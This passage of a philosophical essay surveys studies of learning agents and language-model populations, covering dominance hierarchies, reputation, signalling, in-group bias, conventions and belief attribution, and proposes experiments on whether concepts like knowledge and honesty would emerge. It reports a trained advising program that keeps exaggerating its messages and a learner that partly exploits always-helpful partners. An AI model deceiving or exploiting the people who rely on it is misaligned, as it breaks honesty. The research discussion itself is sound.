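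Agents may not need property to avoid fighting. Rachum, Nakar and colleagues (2024), in *Emergent Dominance Hierarchies in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, report that learning agents invented a dominance hierarchy, enforced it and passed it on to new populations, without being programmed or specially rewarded to do so. The hierarchies were similar in structure to those of chickens, mice and fish. If one of Hume's herders always gave way to the other, they would not fight over the meadow, and neither would have to own it. A hierarchy may therefore serve the same function as a rule of property, though it is worse for whoever has to give way.

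In *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025), self-interested agents learned to commit themselves to joint plans and cooperated more as a result. But once all of them had committed, the rules of the game made them carry out the plan. Ruth's problem, that Adam could stay at home after she had helped him, therefore could not arise. The agents learned to use a device that binds them, but they had no opportunity to learn to keep their word.

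### Reputation without a good name

In *Trust-based Consensus in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2022), agents had to reach agreement although some of them were unreliable. Each learned which neighbours to trust and which to ignore, and they agreed more often as a result. They ended up trusting rather little, and trust could be one-sided. The researchers mention recommending trustworthy agents to others only as a possible extension. These agents therefore had at most something like Craig's proto-knowledge, a private way of picking out informants.

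In *Learning to cooperate with emergent reputation via multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Song, Huang and colleagues (2026) let agents share their opinions of one another. Ten agents met in random pairs, and in each pair one could give up 0.3 of its own payoff to raise the other's by 0.5. Every agent kept a score between −1 and 1 for each of the others and shared its scores with its neighbours in a network. All scores began at 0, and nobody told the agents what a high or low score meant.

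The agents learned to cooperate, whereas ordinary learners without reputations stopped helping altogether, even in an easier version of the game where helping reduced the helper's payoff by only 0.1. Removing gossip sharply reduced cooperation, and removing the agents' own experience of each other prevented it from developing at all. Gossip is useful only if somebody has dealt with the person it is about, just as testimony about the river is useful only if somebody has been there.

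However, the agents' reputations worked differently from human ones. When everyone was connected to everyone else, the agents tended to refuse partners they had helped before and to help partners they had refused. Under most of the standard rules that theorists have proposed for human reputation, people instead help whoever helped last time. The agents could also disagree about what a score meant, so one might treat 0.7 as favourable while another did not. Anna and Clara had the same difficulty when each used her own standard for a good informant, but the agents could cooperate without solving it. This suggests that reputation can work without the shared standard that Craig's account would lead us to expect.

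Some of the agreement was built into the training method rather than spontaneous. Song and colleagues describe the learning as coming entirely from the rewards of the game, but their method also pushed each agent's scores towards the average of its neighbours' scores.

In another of their tests, one learning agent joined nine agents with fixed strategies, two of which always helped everyone. The learner helped those two slightly less often than it helped the rest. Again like the sensible knave, it took some advantage of them but did not exploit them fully, apparently because agents who cared about its reputation would have found out.

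Researchers can instead make reputation matter to agents directly. In *Bottom-Up Reputation Promotes Cooperation with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), an agent's neighbours assigned it a reputation, which changed the reward it got from each exchange. Cooperation spread until the researchers made cheating too rewarding. Hume thought people care what others think of them, and the reputation-adjusted reward is a crude version of that motive. But the researchers supplied the motive, so the experiment shows what it can do without showing that agents would acquire it.

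### Signals that drift

Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen (2026), in *The Algorithmic Advantage*, studied whether a program would learn to give honest advice. The program observes a number, such as the best price for a holiday flat, and sends a message to someone who then chooses a price. At first its messages may mean nothing. It keeps a table of how much reward each message has brought in each situation, and gradually sends the most rewarding ones more often.

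If the adviser and the recipient have the same goal, the messages become informative. Calvano and colleagues prove that, in their basic case, any stable way of signalling achieves at least 98 per cent of the benefit of complete honesty. The benefit may fall slightly short because the program keeps experimenting, so the recipient does not fully trust its messages. The program has no concept of truth and does not value honesty, which fits Williams's view that agents with a common interest have little use for Sincerity.

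If the adviser always wants a somewhat higher price than the recipient does, no stable language develops. For example, a ferryman who profits when people think the ford is deep adds 10 centimetres to the depth he reports. Travellers learn to subtract 10, so he adds 20. In simulations the advising program kept exaggerating, but its messages remained very informative, and both sides did better than in the best equilibrium of the standard theory.

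The agents in this model seem able to pool information without being honest because the recipient always knows how the adviser is currently using its messages. The hunter's neighbours, however, do not know whether he is lying today. The study therefore shows that a hearer who can track a speaker's exaggerations does not need him to be sincere, but it does not solve Williams's problem for hearers who can't. Because only the adviser learns, the study also does not show what would happen if both sides were trying to work each other out.

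### Preferring one's own colour

Köster, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2025) later looked for something like prejudice in agents that began with none (*Tabula rasa agents display emergent in-group behavior*). Eight red and eight blue agents collected coloured resources and then met in pairs, earning more the better their collections matched. An agent's own colour made no difference to what anyone earned. Agents spent some time only with their own colour and some in groups that could include both.

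When the researchers offered a trained agent a choice between a red and a blue partner, it preferred the one of its own colour. This bias faded as the agent gained experience of the other group. It stayed very high when a wall let the groups watch each other but not meet, and disappeared when the layout made agents meet mostly members of the other group. The bias was also greater when agents had trouble telling one particularly bad partner from the rest of its group.

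Fricker's model starts from people who already feel loyal to their own group. These agents had no such loyalty, so unfamiliarity alone can produce part of the problem. Like Ben, who never crosses the ford, the agents behind the wall got no evidence against their bias. Where agents could meet, ordinary learning corrected the bias without any special virtue. But choosing a partner is different from judging whether to believe someone, and these agents had nothing to tell each other.

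### Populations of language models

In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024), groups of 24 language-model agents played a naming game. In each round, two agents each chose one of ten letters. They gained 100 points if they matched and lost 50 if they did not. Each agent remembered its last five games and was not told that it belonged to a larger group.

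The groups nevertheless settled on a single letter, within about 15 rounds for three of the four models. Groups of 200 also reached agreement. Menger's traders settle on salt in a similar way, without deciding to. The chosen letter is a convention in the full sense, because any of the others would have worked too. The result is relevant to the need to coordinate, which underlies Hume's rules about who owns what. We learn little from it about any particular normative concept, since a letter has no consequences beyond the game.

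A group could also develop a preference that its members had lacked at first. When the only choices were the letters Q and M, agents based on one model picked M 50.8 per cent of the time in their first game, close to chance. By the third game they picked it 56.3 per cent of the time, and M was then more likely to become the convention. A few agents that kept choosing the other letter could sometimes change an established convention. With one model, a single agent in a group of 48 (about 2 per cent) was enough, while with another it took 67 per cent of the group.

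Human influence appears even in this simple game. When the agents could choose from the whole alphabet, they converged on the letter A because nearly all of them were biased toward it from the start. This bias presumably came from their training text. It would be much harder to find and remove everything in that text about fairness or keeping one's word.

*Cooperate or Collapse* (2024) tested whether language-model agents could cooperate to sustain a shared resource that would run out if they took too much. All but the most powerful models failed, and even the best succeeded in fewer than 54 per cent of runs. Being able to talk to each other contributed a lot to the agents' success. These results are for 2024 models and are weak evidence about what newer ones can do. Researchers still use the simulation. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026)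 examines whether agents sharing such a resource can change their own institutions.

The study bears on the need for rules about scarce goods, but even a perfect score would not show that the agents had invented such rules. The researchers sometimes also supplied the moral reasoning. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) describes a version in which they reminded each agent that the resource would shrink if everyone took more than a certain amount. That reminder draws on a long-standing question in human ethics, "What if everybody did that?", so an agent that takes less after receiving it has had human help with the moral reasoning.

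*Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (2024) studied reputation by testing whether language-model agents would develop norms of helping those who help others. The agents played a game over many generations in which one agent could give something to another. People have written about such norms for thousands of years, so if the agents adopt one, it may be because the norm works in the game or because the game resembles stories in their training data.

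### Telling belief from knowledge

Experiments on single models test whether they have mastered the human concepts, regardless of what the models might need them for. *Belief in the Machine* (2024) tests whether language models can distinguish belief, knowledge and fact. Suppose the ford has flooded, and Clara tells a model, "I believe the ford is safe. Do I believe the ford is safe?" The correct answer is yes. The researchers found that models such as GPT-4 had trouble confirming that speakers held false beliefs they had stated in the first person.

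Craig's inquirers need to distinguish what an informant believes from what is true, or they could never discover that she was wrong. The models' mistake might therefore suggest that they lack part of the concept of knowledge, or they may only be answering a different question. *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase* (2026) extends the test to 18 verbs and compares instructions that require, permit or forbid checking the facts. According to the paper, a model that denies that Clara believes the ford is safe is checking whether it is safe, although she asked only what she believes. A helpful person might do the same if Clara was about to cross.

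*Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (2025) is closer to Fricker's concern, since it is about how a text's attributed source affects a model's evaluation of it. However, a language model could have learned any such bias from prejudiced people, so the bias does not show that artificial agents would develop it among themselves. The agents that preferred their own colour are better evidence for that, although their preference was less like disbelief.

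### An experiment that could tell the difference

A more decisive experiment would train agents from scratch and vary only the conditions that are important according to the genealogy being tested. To test Craig's account, researchers could have agents cross a simulated river that each can observe only in places. One agent could send another an initially meaningless signal about a third. Some agents, like Clara, would lose a great deal by trusting a wrong answer, while others, like Anna, would lose little. The sender would share the receiver's gains and losses, so it would have no reason to lie.

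The researchers would compare populations that differ in how they get information:

- Agents who read one common memory should have no use for the signal.
- Agents with separate memories who always deal with the same partner should adapt the signal to that partner's needs.
- Agents with separate memories who deal with strangers should settle on a signal with a standard high enough for almost anyone, if Craig is right.

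If the strangers settled on a signal for informants who are right 80 per cent of the time, or used a different signal for each level of risk, the pressure towards one high standard would be weaker than Craig thought. In a further version, the agents could pass on exact figures for each informant's reliability. If they then never developed a general mark of approval, the figures would serve the same function as the concept of knowledge, and some agents would have the need without having the concept.

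Suppose the strangers develop a mark for good informants. If separate populations use different signals for it, the choice of signal is a convention. To test whether the mark expresses a concept, the researchers could stop the training and set a new task, such as choosing someone to fetch a parcel from the far bank. Agents who chose those whom others had marked would be using the mark for a new purpose. The researchers could also test whether agents withheld the mark from someone who had been right just as often but had never been near the river.

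Evidence of obligation would depend partly on who objects when an agent breaks a rule. *Normative Expectations in Human and Nonhuman Animals* contrasts "I do not like your behavior" with "Your behavior is inappropriate". Dislike is enough to explain the complaints if only the victim makes them. They are harder to explain without a shared standard if bystanders with nothing to gain also complain, and agents treat the complaint as applying to themselves when they do the same thing.

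Testing Williams's account requires a different design, because an agent built only to earn points from the game cannot come to value honesty for its own sake. Researchers would have to let agents vary in how much private satisfaction, possibly none, they get from telling the truth. Successful agents would pass on their level of satisfaction to the next generation. With the hunter's figures, selfish agents should lie when the chance of discovery is below 25 per cent, so one population could face a 10 per cent chance and another 40 per cent. In some populations, agents could also see how much a possible partner cared about honesty.

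If Williams is right, this care should spread where lies are hard to detect but honest characters are easy to recognise. At a 40 per cent chance of discovery, the penalty would be enough without it. The researchers could then remove the penalty, since *A lineage explanation of human normative guidance* suggests measuring how far someone values a norm for its own sake by how little compliance depends on external reward. Agents who stayed honest without the penalty would still meet only part of Williams's account, because he also requires people to make sense of honesty through other things they value.

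Researchers could run the same tests on language models. If models with a complete common memory still asked each other who knew about the ford, and vouched for one another's answers, they would be using the concept of knowledge where it served no purpose, most likely because they had learned it from human writing. If they stopped asking, that would show much less, because people don't ask the way to a place they can already see, and the models could be copying that from human writing too.
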